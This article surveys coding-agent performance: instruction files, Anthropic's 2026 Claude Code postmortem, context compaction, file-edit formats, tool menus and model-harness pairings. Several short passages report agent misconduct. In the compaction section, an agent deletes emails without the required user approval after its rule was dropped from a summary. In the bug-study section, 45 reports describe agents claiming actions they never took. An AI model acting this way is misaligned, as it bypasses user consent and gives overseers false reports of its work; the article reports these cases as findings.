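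Zhang's team reports larger gains. Expert-written rules raised success from 50.0% to 63.8%, and so did a random selection of other people's rule files. Rules for the wrong kind of programming worked about as well as rules for the right kind. The researchers propose that any set of instructions makes the model work more carefully. A simpler explanation is that the baseline was low by chance. The team compared all seven sets of rules with the same single round of attempts without rules. When it later averaged three such rounds, success without rules was 60.3%, much closer to the results with them.

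Zhang's team also left project-specific rules out of its experiments, although these made up 64.9% of the rules in the files it had collected. It therefore tested general advice such as "follow code style", which a capable model may already know. The team also recommends prohibitions over positive instructions, based on a test in which it removed each of 18 rules in turn. The three rules that helped were all prohibitions, the four that hurt were all positive instructions, and the other 11 made little difference. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, since the pattern weakens when they count only larger effects. Only the rule against refactoring (reorganising) unrelated code had a statistically significant effect by itself. Success fell by 20 points without it, but the researchers acknowledge that this result would not survive a strict correction for testing 18 rules.

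All the experiments that measured correctness used Python, which models handle unusually well. An instruction file might help more with an obscure language or a private codebase.

### Too little text and too much

Adding text to supply information an agent lacks can also give it more irrelevant information. *RepoMirage* (2026) gives an idea of how much missing information hurts performance. It weakened the clues that connect parts of a repository, so that agents had to work out the connections themselves. Average success fell from 66.80% to 25.25%, and to about 17% on tasks that required tracing a chain of dependencies across files. A harness can also drop useful text partway through a session, as Claude Code's did in spring 2026.

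Some evidence on excess text comes from tasks simpler than coding. *Skill Issue* (Kyle, 2026), a guide from the firm HumanLayer, cites tests of 18 models by the company Chroma. Each model had to find a fact in a long text, and accuracy fell as the text grew, even though the task stayed simple. Accuracy fell more steeply when the question and the relevant passage shared little wording or meaning. Kyle concedes that this task is quite different from coding with an agent.

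*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) compared giving a model whole files with giving it compressed extracts, on 70 SWE-bench Verified tasks that required changes to several files. The model solved at least as many tasks with the extracts, which contained between a quarter and a third as much text. Whole files used about 94,000 tokens of context per solved task, compared with 19,000 to 26,000 for the extracts. But the researchers told the model where the changes belonged and gave it only one attempt. An agent that has to find the right place itself may need more of the surrounding code.

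The median instruction file is 818 words long, which is short compared with the code and command output an agent reads during a task. Zhang's team found no decline in success as it increased the number of rules from zero to 50, and Gloaguen's team found no relation between a file's length and success. So if an instruction file does harm, it is more likely because its instructions require unnecessary work than because it is too long.

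HumanLayer advises developers to write the file by hand and keep it concise, and its own is under 60 lines. Kyle reads the ETH study as confirming this advice. The study offers some support for writing by hand, since developers' files did slightly better than generated ones, but it doesn't show that shorter files work better. Kyle also guesses that human-written files barely helped because they contained too many conditional rules, but the study never isolated such rules. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that nobody had tested the usual advice on length in a controlled comparison. In that study's 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the file's structure had no detectable effect on whether the agent complied.

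### What belongs in the file

The AGENTS.md file for opshin, a compiler project in Khatri's experiment, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, an agent would have to start the tests and wait to find that out. It can more easily find which folders hold the compiler and the tests, using a single command that lists the folders, and it would probably run that command even if the file described them.

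Without the file, Claude Code started the full test suite an average of 3.67 times per run. With the file, it started the suite 2.44 times, and the average run fell from 45 minutes to 34. The file's warning didn't improve the success rate, and Codex was no faster with it. Khatri noticed the pattern only after the experiment and had only a few opshin tasks, so the size of the saving is uncertain, but it makes sense that running the full suite less often saves time.

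The file should therefore contain things the agent needs and cannot easily find out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes architecture descriptions, which may duplicate what a search would find when needed, from short project-specific commands, which can prevent enough failed exploration to justify a permanent place in the context. HumanLayer's file has six examples of using the firm's own command-line program for its issue tracker. No model could have learned those commands in training, and the examples replaced thousands of tokens of tool descriptions. The note that a script regenerates auth.ts every night belongs in the file for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues expect such information to stay useful as models improve, because training can teach general good practice but not one organisation's priorities.

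Every line in an instruction file also has to stay accurate. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu found that Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices unless the researchers added a corrective sentence. An overview of the codebase is especially risky because it can become wrong whenever someone moves code.

Kyle recommends putting details in separate files that the agent opens only when it needs them. This keeps the main file short, but the details help only if the agent opens those files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents without a reminder opened a separate policy file in only 12 of 347 runs.

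For rules that apply throughout a project, the main instruction file is at least a better place than the conversation. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), a benchmark of coding over several rounds of requests, found that agents' compliance declined less for rules in repository files than for rules in the user's messages. But agents in a study of 20,574 real sessions still broke rules they had been given. An automatic check works better than text alone for rules that can be checked that way. According to *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a system called ContextCov, which turns rules from AGENTS.md into automatic checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

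## Claude Code in spring 2026: changes to the harness that made the agent worse

Developers write the instruction file, but the harness assembles the rest of an agent's context, and a change to the harness can make the agent worse for many users at once. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less capable. Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

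| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Fault that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April (v2.1.101) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April (v2.1.116) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that none of the three changes altered the models' weights. The same models did worse work because the software around them had changed. Anthropic reports a measured effect for only one of the changes, so it is unclear how much worse the work became.

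### Less reasoning and fewer words

Claude models write out reasoning before they act, and an effort setting controls how much. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users waited so long for a reply that the interface seemed frozen, and the extra reasoning used up their usage limits. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so the company made it the default on 4 March.

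A dialog box explained the change, but users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added start-up notices and a more visible effort selector. Most people still stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company restored high as the default. Opus 4.7, released later that month, has an even higher default.

Anthropic added the instruction to be brief because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. The company says this habit makes the model smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens. The new line in the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of every context, limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline in performance. During the later investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to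 measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The postmortem doesn't explain why the limit hurt performance. One possibility is that the text between tool calls stays in the context and serves as notes on what the agent has found and plans to do next. Under the repair test, this was a context failure, because different text would have prevented it. The effort setting fits none of the four kinds of failure, because it changed only how much the model reasoned and left the agent's information, tools, feedback and permissions as they were.

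### What prompt caching saves

The third change has to do with the cost of long conversations. The harness resends the whole history at every step, and processing it all from scratch each time would be slow and expensive. With prompt caching, the server saves the results of processing the beginning of a request, called the prefix, and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same text.

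According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, text read from the cache costs roughly 10% of the normal input price. A request with 100,000 cached tokens of history and 2,000 new ones therefore costs about as much as 12,000 tokens at the normal price, compared with 102,000 without the cache (excluding the separate charge for writing to the cache). But any change in the prefix forces the server to reprocess everything after the change, so Claude Code puts the parts that rarely change first. The system prompt and tool definitions come before CLAUDE.md, which comes before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), the team once broke this arrangement by putting a detailed timestamp in the system prompt. The team now treats a low rate of cache use as an incident, like an outage.

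The cache also expires when a session is idle. By default, the main conversation stays cached for an hour for subscribers within their plan's limits and for five minutes for users who pay through the API. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team described an extreme case on Hacker News. If a user with 900,000 tokens of context came back after more than an hour, their first new message would write all of those tokens to the cache and use up a large part of their limit.

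### The fault that discarded earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the history, so at each step the model has the reasons for its earlier edits and tool calls. To make idle sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic decided to remove the older reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Cherny says the team had also tried educating users, suggesting that they clear old conversations, and removing old messages or tool results, but removing reasoning had worked best.

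With the code that shipped on 26 March, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request, not just the first, carried an instruction to delete all the reasoning except the latest block. A message sent while the agent was using a tool started a new turn, so the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current work. It still had a record of its past actions, but fewer and fewer of the reasons for them.

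Suppose the agent in the login example works out that a script generates auth.ts, so it must edit the template instead. After it makes the edit, the harness discards its reasoning. At the next step, the history shows a changed template and an auth.ts that still contains the bug. The agent may investigate the file's origin again, or edit auth.ts directly, which it had already decided against. Users reported this sort of behaviour, describing forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

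The fault also defeated the purpose of the change. Each request left out reasoning that the previous one had contained, so the prefix no longer matched and the server had to reprocess much of the history. Anthropic believes this explains the separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast.

No published figure shows how much the fault reduced the agent's success. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They removed earlier reasoning from long histories before a model summarised them, then measured how well the agent reproduced research papers. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6, one of the models in Anthropic's incident, had no measurable drop. But they used only three papers and removed reasoning only when the history was due for a summary, whereas Claude Code's fault removed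 it on every turn.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the decline

The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, so a test that starts a fresh session and runs without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

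Afterwards, Anthropic had its automated reviewer check the faulty code changes again. Opus 4.7 found the fault when it had all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The reviewer therefore needed both enough context and a good enough model.

The overall decline was also hard to recognise because the three changes affected different users at different times. Agents vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. One Hacker News commenter repeatedly asked Claude for a plan based on an essay, which he changed only to clear up one ambiguity after the first attempt. The first plan was excellent, the next attempts were far worse, and the last was about as good as the first. Small declines can easily disappear in this variation. If an agent passes 70% of 500 tasks, the difference between two independent rounds has a standard error of

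√(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2.9 percentage points,

so a single comparison could not reliably detect a three-point drop.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to continue measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More employees will use the exact public version, and the code reviewer will have access to more repositories. The company also added a rule to its CLAUDE.md that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model.

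### Criticism from users

Many users were angrier about the company's earlier replies than about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first implied that users were largely to blame, then said it had made some of the changes for their benefit. Some users said they felt "gaslit". A senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That drop is far larger than the one effect Anthropic published, but the two figures measure different things.

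The comments in Hacker News' *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* include more specific objections. Several people disputed that idle sessions were a "corner case", because they routinely left a session for hours and expected to resume it with everything intact. Even the intended single removal would have taken away something they relied on. Others noted that lowering the effort and demanding brevity were deliberate decisions, which a better code reviewer would not have stopped. The longer trials and broader evaluations address that objection better than improved code review does. One user asked why the extra quality checks promised after an earlier postmortem, in September 2025, had caught neither the fault nor the prompt change. Some commenters found the new account clear and honest.

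Critics also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but attributed the Claude Code problems to the technical causes in the postmortem. It says it never intentionally degrades its models. Still, all three changes were meant to reduce the amount of text that the models processed or wrote. Reducing it shortens users' waits, lets them do more within their limits, and lowers Anthropic's costs.

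The postmortem may not cover everything users noticed. An analysis included with the AMD complaint claimed that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny replied that a new display setting hid reasoning without reducing it, which had probably distorted the analysis. He also named two changes that could have had a real effect. One was the lower default effort, which came too late to explain a drop in February. The other was adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason. It was introduced on 9 February, and the postmortem doesn't mention it.

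### What compaction loses

Even a harness without faults discards reasoning during compaction, when a summary replaces a long history. Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation, followed by an instruction to summarise it, and keeps the same system prompt and tool definitions so the request can use the cache. Codex works in much the same way. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that Codex warns users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

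Summaries are especially likely to drop rules about how to work. Salle and colleagues used language models to check which of the users' 269 requirements in 44 real coding sessions survived the next summary. The summaries dropped 19% of the requirements, or 24.5% according to a second judge. They dropped 6.2% of feature requests, but 35.9% of instructions on how to work and 36.8% of instructions on what to leave alone.

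The losses also accumulate. In tasks with three rules against cheating, the first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same no matter how often the harness compacted their histories. Their unfinished work was still on disk, where they could reread it, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Rules in CLAUDE.md avoid this loss because Claude Code reloads the file from disk after each compaction.

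*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of the rules inserted into long histories. Most of the models writing the summaries were small, and many of the histories were unrelated conversations joined together, which probably made the rules easier to overlook. The same team also tested an agent that had to suggest emails for deletion and wait for the user's agreement before acting. It deleted none before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so forgetting was not the only cause. Keeping a separate list of the user's rules and attaching it to each summary preserved over 90% of them.

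A summary can also lead an agent to reverse a decision. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) examines a session in which an agent had to stop a terminal program from adding stray spaces and line breaks to copied text. The agent decided to modify the program's own copy function, but recorded this decision only in its reasoning. After compaction, it told the user that this was impossible. The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs with the full history, but in only 13 of 35 with the harness's standard summary.

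The model writing the summary never received the reasoning, and 26 of the 35 summaries stated flatly that the plan could not work. Some agents then treated this claim as if they had confirmed it themselves. Agents with the full history sometimes raised the same doubts, but they also had the earlier reasoning that resolved them. On a newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the standard summary led the agent to abandon the plan in all 20 runs. But this is a single case, which the researchers chose because compaction had already gone wrong there.

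A harness can instead save the full history outside the context and let the agent search it. *You don't need long context* (2026) argues that long tasks may need their history but don't need all of it in the context at once. The agent still has to detect that something is missing. *CliffCompaction* (2026) warns that when a summary is mostly right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't return to the original files. Salle's team found no general improvement from saving the history to a file.

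Woolford and Suzuki had more success with a method Woolford designed, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word, states what is missing and provides a search tool. With it, the agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs. When they removed the explanation of what was missing, it did so in 20 of 35, a difference that could be chance. However, 8 of 37 searches were about earlier designs or decisions when agents had the explanation, compared with none of 37 when they didn't, even though the same tool could still have returned the plan.

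## Edit formats and tool menus: changing only the tools

The three changes in Claude Code affected how much its models reasoned and wrote, and how much of that reasoning they kept. Changing only the tools in a harness can also change an agent's results.

Anthropic's *Tool search tool* gives a typical tool definition, for a tool named `get_weather`. The definition has a one-line description, "Get the weather at a specific location", and an input schema, which lists the inputs and the form each must take. The inputs are a required location and an optional unit, either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Even if a tool's code works, the input may be hard to write correctly, the model may pick the wrong tool from a long list, or the output may omit what the model needs or make it hard to find.

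A schema can rule out malformed calls without showing how to make a useful one. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a support-ticket tool whose schema requires the due date to be text but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or whether a user's ID looks like "12345" or "USR-12345". When Anthropic added sample calls to tool definitions, accuracy on complicated inputs rose from 72% to 90%. This was an internal test of a feature the company sells, and it wasn't specific to coding.

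### One edit in three formats

For a coding agent, the call that most often has to be exact is the one that edits a file. Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, compared three formats for it. Suppose that auth.ts should lock an account after five failed logins, but locks it only after six:

```
11  function isLocked(attempts: number) {
12      return attempts > 5;
13  }
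```

The fix is to change `>` to `>=` on line 12. Codex uses a patch format, in which a minus sign marks a line to remove, a plus sign marks a line to add, and the unmarked lines show where the change belongs:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: auth.ts
@@
 function isLocked(attempts: number) {
-    return attempts > 5;
+    return attempts >= 5;
 }
*** End Patch
```

The model has to write all of this as one block of text that follows OpenAI's rules.

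Claude Code and most other harnesses use exact replacement. The model supplies the old text and the new text, and the tool swaps one for the other:

```
file: auth.ts
old:  "    return attempts > 5;"
new:  "    return attempts >= 5;"
```

Bölük's own format, hashline, changes the output of the reading tool as well as the input of the editing tool. Each line that the model reads comes with its number and a tag of two or three characters, a hash that the harness computes from the line's content. The model then refers to the tag and doesn't retype the old line:

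```
read:  11:a3|function isLocked(attempts: number) {
       12:f1|    return attempts > 5;
       13:0e|}

edit:  replace 12:f1 with "    return attempts >= 5;"
```

Exact replacement compares the old text with the file character by character. If auth.ts indents line 12 with a tab and the model writes four spaces, the two lines can look identical on a screen but don't match. The tool returns the error "String to replace not found in file" and changes nothing. The model has diagnosed the bug correctly but needs one or more extra steps to match the indentation. The tool also refuses the edit if the old text occurs twice, because it can't determine which copy to change.

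Giving only a line number would be simpler but less safe. The programmer antirez, who designed a similar tag-based tool for an agent that runs on his own computer, points out that the user may be editing the same file or may have switched to another version of the code. The model may also be wrong about what the line contains. Retyping the old text guards against these problems because the tool makes the change only if the file still contains that text. A tag provides most of the same protection and uses only a few tokens. If an earlier edit has pushed everything down by three lines, the model's tag for line 12 probably won't match the new line 12, and the tool refuses the edit. The check isn't perfect, because lines with the same content, such as a closing bracket on its own, have the same tag.

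### Bölük's experiment

Bölük, a security researcher, ran the comparison in oh-my-pi, a harness he maintains as a hobby. He took random files from React, a JavaScript library, and put one small bug in each, such as a swapped operator, a flipped true/false value or a missing check. The prompt named the file, and often the function, and described the bug in plain English. Sixteen models attempted each of the 180 tasks three times in each format. When the agent stopped, a script compared its file with the original.

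Patch was the worst format for nearly every model. Grok 4's patches failed 50.7% of the time and GLM-4.7's failed 46.2%. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with patch and 68.3% with hashline. MiniMax's success rate more than doubled. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer output tokens because it no longer had to retry failed edits.

Under the repair test, these are clear tools failures, because the models, the tasks and the facts in the prompt were the same in every format. But patch is a harsh baseline for models that aren't OpenAI's, since OpenAI has talked about training its own models to use the format well, according to Willison (2026). Someone running Grok in a harness with exact replacement would not have had the 6.7% success rate.

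Against exact replacement, hashline did as well or better for most models, but the gains were smaller. Gemini 3 Flash solved 78.3% of the tasks, five points more than with replacement. If each format had 540 independent runs and a success rate near 75%, the difference between two formats would have a standard error of

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 540) ≈ 2.6 percentage points,

so chance could account for much of Gemini's gain, though not for Grok's.

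The tasks also make the edit format matter more than it would in ordinary work. The agent didn't have to find the bug or work out what was wrong, so it had little to do except write the change. On a longer task, a bad format would still waste steps, but switching to a better one wouldn't help an agent that had misread the problem. All the files came from one JavaScript project. Each fix was compared with the original file, so an agent could fail with a different but valid fix.

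A smaller test found no clear winner. nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, gave three models similar tasks in three programming languages, with 20 tasks per language and one attempt at each. The first figure in each pair is for exact replacement and the second is for hashline:

| Model | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% → 70% | 80% → 85% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 90% |
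| GPT-4.1 mini | 65% → 50% | 75% → 70% | 45% → 55% |

In total, the models solved 143 of 180 tasks with replacement and 136 with hashline. A five-point difference in the table is one task, so only the drops in Python are large enough to be interesting. The hashline figures come from earlier runs. nwyin also notes that Bölük's setup checked the code after each edit and returned any errors to the model. If every format had this feedback, the feedback alone can't explain their different results, but it may have helped models recover from mistakes more in some formats than in others.

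nwyin kept records of the failed edits, and they are a useful check on the usual explanation. Of 134 replacement edits, 20 failed, and only one of those failed because of stray whitespace. In about eight, the model had copied line numbers into the old text, and in about eleven it had invented text that wasn't in the file. A feature that tolerated small whitespace differences never came into use. For these models, at least, the whitespace slip is real but rare. nwyin calls the copied line numbers a model bug. A tool could probably have prevented them, though, by leaving the numbers out when it displayed the file or by removing them from the edit.

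### Formats that suit one model and not another

Training a model on a format doesn't necessarily make the format reliable. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, trained small open models to write edits in several formats and measured their success on five sets of tasks. These are the averages for one model with 7 billion parameters:

| How the model wrote the change | Tasks solved |
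|---|---|
| The whole code again | 57.1% |
| A patch located by line number | 33.2% |
| The same patch, with line numbers shown in the input | 37.7% |
| A patch located by the surrounding text | 54.4% |
| Whole functions, located by their text | 57.3% |

The model made mistakes with line numbers even when they appeared next to the code. Patches located by surrounding text worked much better, but not as well as full rewrites. Cheng and colleagues suggest that because models learn from complete, well-formed code, a whole function is more natural for them to write than a patch of disconnected lines. Much larger models may handle fragments better.

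Amazon's coding tool Kiro already lets a model name a method or function and replace it, delete it or insert code beside it. In one example from Amazon's benchmarks, adding a function this way took 96 tokens instead of 361.

Stronger models don't always handle unfamiliar tools better. Willison reports that the programmer Armin Ronacher found Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes write malformed calls to the edit tool in Pi, the harness from which Bölük developed oh-my-pi. Ronacher did not find this problem in older Claude models. He thinks Anthropic trained the newer models heavily on Claude Code's own edit tool, so they do worse with a tool that resembles it but has different inputs. If he is right, an independent harness may need different edit tools for different models.

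Hashline has changed since the experiment. In a later release of oh-my-pi, an anchor is valid only if the whole file matches the version that the model read. antirez had considered a similar design and explained that using one checksum for the whole file reduces the tokens needed for edits, but that a change anywhere in the file makes the tool reject an edit somewhere else.

### From special tools to a plain shell

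The idea of designing tools for models rather than for people goes back to 2024. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton used the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands an agent can use and the outputs it gets back. Their agent ran GPT-4 Turbo and had special commands for searching a project, viewing 100 lines of a file at a time, and editing. The edit command rejected any change that introduced a syntax error. With these tools the agent solved 18.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 11.0% when it had only a shell. But with a search command that showed one match at a time, it solved only 12.0%, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no special search command. The agent tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget.

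Models now do far better with a shell alone. Willison reports that Claude 4.5 Opus solved 76.8% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Flash solved 75.8% on a version of SWE-bench Verified in which the only tool is bash, a standard shell. A strong model can therefore do a great deal without special tools, but these scores don't show that such tools have stopped helping, because the tasks and the models both differ from those in the Princeton experiment.

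In a shell, the agent could fix auth.ts with the standard text-editing program `sed`:

```
sed -i 's/attempts > 5/attempts >= 5/' auth.ts
```

If the file doesn't contain `attempts > 5`, `sed` changes nothing, prints nothing and reports success, whereas exact replacement would return an error. An agent that uses `sed` therefore has to check the file afterwards, or it can continue working from a false assumption, like the agent that built a website outside its Git repository.

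Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* became a popular argument for having fewer tools. It describes d0, an internal agent that writes database queries to answer employees' questions about company data, but doesn't work on a codebase. The old version had 17 tools, including several for looking up the structure of the data, one for planning the analysis and one for checking a query's syntax. The published code for the new version has two, one that runs shell commands and one that runs queries, although the text mentions only one. The agent now directly reads the files that describe the company's data, using commands such as `grep` and `cat`.

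| Average over five queries | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Queries answered successfully | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |
| Steps | about 12 | about 7 |

The rise from 80% to 100% is a difference of one query out of five. Vercel says that the old version took 100 steps on its worst query, which would put the average over the five queries above 20, so the reported average of 12 must exclude that run or one of the numbers is wrong. Vercel also shortened its prompt and removed the code that selected information for the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tools. Vercel sells the sandbox that the new version uses, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

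The drop in time and tokens is still large, and Vercel's explanation is believable. Its engineers had built tools to protect the model from complicated data that Opus 4.5 could read for itself. They add that letting the model read the data directly worked only because the files were already well organised and clearly named, so good context is part of the explanation.

Bölük improved his agents by adding a special mechanism, Hashline, while Vercel improved its agent by removing many of its special tools. These results are compatible because a tool is more likely to help if it does something the model does badly, and models have different weaknesses. With Hashline, the model doesn't have to retype text exactly, which some models do unreliably. Several of Vercel's tools did planning that the model could already do itself.

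### The cost of a long menu

Every tool definition takes up context before the agent does any work. Users can add many definitions by connecting outside services, each with its own set of tools. In an example from Anthropic, five services have 58 tools that use about 55,000 tokens. The number of tools is a poor guide to how much context they use. GitHub's 35 tools use about 26,000 tokens, or about 740 each, while Slack's 11 use about 21,000, or about 1,900 each. In some of Anthropic's internal setups, tool definitions have used 134,000 tokens.

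Long menus also make it harder for a model to choose the right tool. Anthropic says the most common failures are picking the wrong tool and filling in the wrong inputs, especially when names are similar, as with `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to its documentation, Claude gets significantly worse at choosing tools when it has more than 30–50. Claude Code has 43 tools before a user connects any others, which is within that range.

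Anthropic's remedy is to load tool definitions on demand. The model starts with a search tool, which uses about 500 tokens, and perhaps a few tools it needs all the time. When it searches for "github", for example, the harness adds the full definitions of the matching tools, usually three to five. Since the new definitions come after the existing text, they don't invalidate the prompt cache. In Anthropic's internal tests with large sets of tools, Opus 4's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%.

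These tests covered the use of connected services, not programming, so they don't show how much a coding agent would gain. The newer model had less to gain, which suggests that more capable models handle long menus better. Searching also takes an extra step, and the agent may miss a useful tool if its description doesn't match the search. Anthropic says the feature is less useful with fewer than ten tools, or when a session needs all of them.

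### Output that hides the answer

A correct call to the right tool can still return too much text. An agent that opens a 10-megabyte log to count its errors may fill its context with lines it doesn't need. Bölük complains that Claude Code wasted hundreds of thousands of tokens by passing on the raw records of its helper agents' work, so he made the helpers in his own harness return structured results.

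Anthropic describes a more general solution, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools and returns only the result. In its example, the model must find which members of a 20-person team have exceeded their travel budgets. With ordinary tool calls, more than 2,000 expense items would enter the context and the model would have to add them up. A program can do this outside the context and return two or three names. On complex research tasks, this approach reduced average token use from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on one internal test of finding information rose only slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%. These are again the company's own results, and the tasks didn't involve coding.

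A program that shortens its output to only totals can hide an odd entry that would have revealed a mistake. Anthropic recommends ordinary tool calls when the model needs to reason about all the intermediate results.

### What breaks in the products themselves

All these comparisons assume that the tools work as their designers intended, but in real products they often don't. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,864 bugs that users had reported: 2,343 in Claude Code, 1,192 in Codex and 329 in Google's Gemini CLI. They started with GitHub reports that were labelled as bugs and that developers had closed by 12 December 2025, then removed duplicates, obsolete reports and user errors. They read each remaining report and its discussion to decide what had gone wrong and where.

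| Part of the product | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Calls to tools and outside services | 37.6% |
| Running and monitoring commands | 25.0% |
| User interface | 16.3% |
| Session state and memory | 9.1% |
| Model reasoning and planning | 6.4% |
| Building prompts and managing context | 5.6% |

The largest group of symptoms was trouble communicating with a server (18.3%), such as rejected requests and timeouts. Problems with the terminal's display or keyboard input made up 14.0%, and commands that hung, stopped early or wouldn't run made up 12.7%. File edits that went missing or changed the wrong content made up 3.1% (121 bugs). In one Codex bug, the agent printed a patch on the screen but never applied it. In another 45 reports, an agent said it had done something it hadn't.

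Nearly two thirds of the bugs were in the parts that call tools and run commands, and the researchers attributed only 10.0% to the model's logic or behaviour. These numbers don't prove that most agent failures lie outside the model. People use a bug tracker to report faults in a product, and the researchers didn't count an ordinary model mistake as a bug unless it happened consistently. They acknowledge that developers often tolerate or correct poor output without reporting it. They also inferred where each bug lay without reproducing it.

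The categories also cover more than the tool interface. They include rejected logins and broken connections, which may stop an agent from working at all, but a better tool description wouldn't fix these problems. The study is better evidence of how harnesses break than of how often they cause an agent to fail at a task.

Some of the bugs misled the model as well as the user. The researchers found that many failures people blamed on the product came from hidden errors in earlier commands, or from commands that returned no useful feedback. They recommend that a harness flag results that may be unreliable, so the model can pause, try again or ask the user.

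## Three models in six harnesses: how much depends on the model

A better edit tool can help a model that writes malformed patches, but developers usually choose a whole model and a whole harness. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, measured how much each choice matters. The researchers, at Singapore Management University, had in mind teams that must keep their code on their own machines. They picked three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor. They put each model in six harnesses, and each of the 18 pairings made one attempt at the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

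| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | Mini-SWE-Agent | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover | Agentless | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 63 | 57 | 22 | 19 | 39 | 44 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 49 | 51 | 28 | 23 | 28 |
| Devstral-Small | 44 | 54 | 22 | 31 | 27 | 17 | 37 |

The first four harnesses run the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step. AutoCodeRover lets the model search the code's classes and methods, then has it write a patch. Agentless takes the model through fixed stages and never lets it run a command. Zhao's team left out AutoCodeRover's regression tests and the tests that Agentless normally runs on its patches. Every model scores lowest in one of these two harnesses, so part of each gap comes from comparing agents that can test their work freely with agents that can't.

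That explains most of GLM's gap, which shrinks from 28 points to 9 if we count only the four loops. Qwen's gap is still 41 points and Devstral's 32. Nearly all of Qwen's comes from SWE-agent, where it solved only 22 tasks. GLM solved 51 tasks in SWE-agent, as many as in any other harness, so SWE-agent can't simply be a bad harness. Devstral did badly in the shell-only Mini-SWE-Agent, yet Qwen solved 57 tasks there. Devstral did best in OpenHands. Its makers developed it with the company behind OpenHands, so its training may have suited it to that harness, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

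Results like these make it hard to blame either the model or the harness alone. Devstral solved 22 tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent. Moving Devstral to OpenHands raised the score to 54, while keeping Mini-SWE-Agent and replacing Devstral with Qwen raised it to 57. Either change would have prevented many of the failures, so those failures count as both harness failures and model failures.

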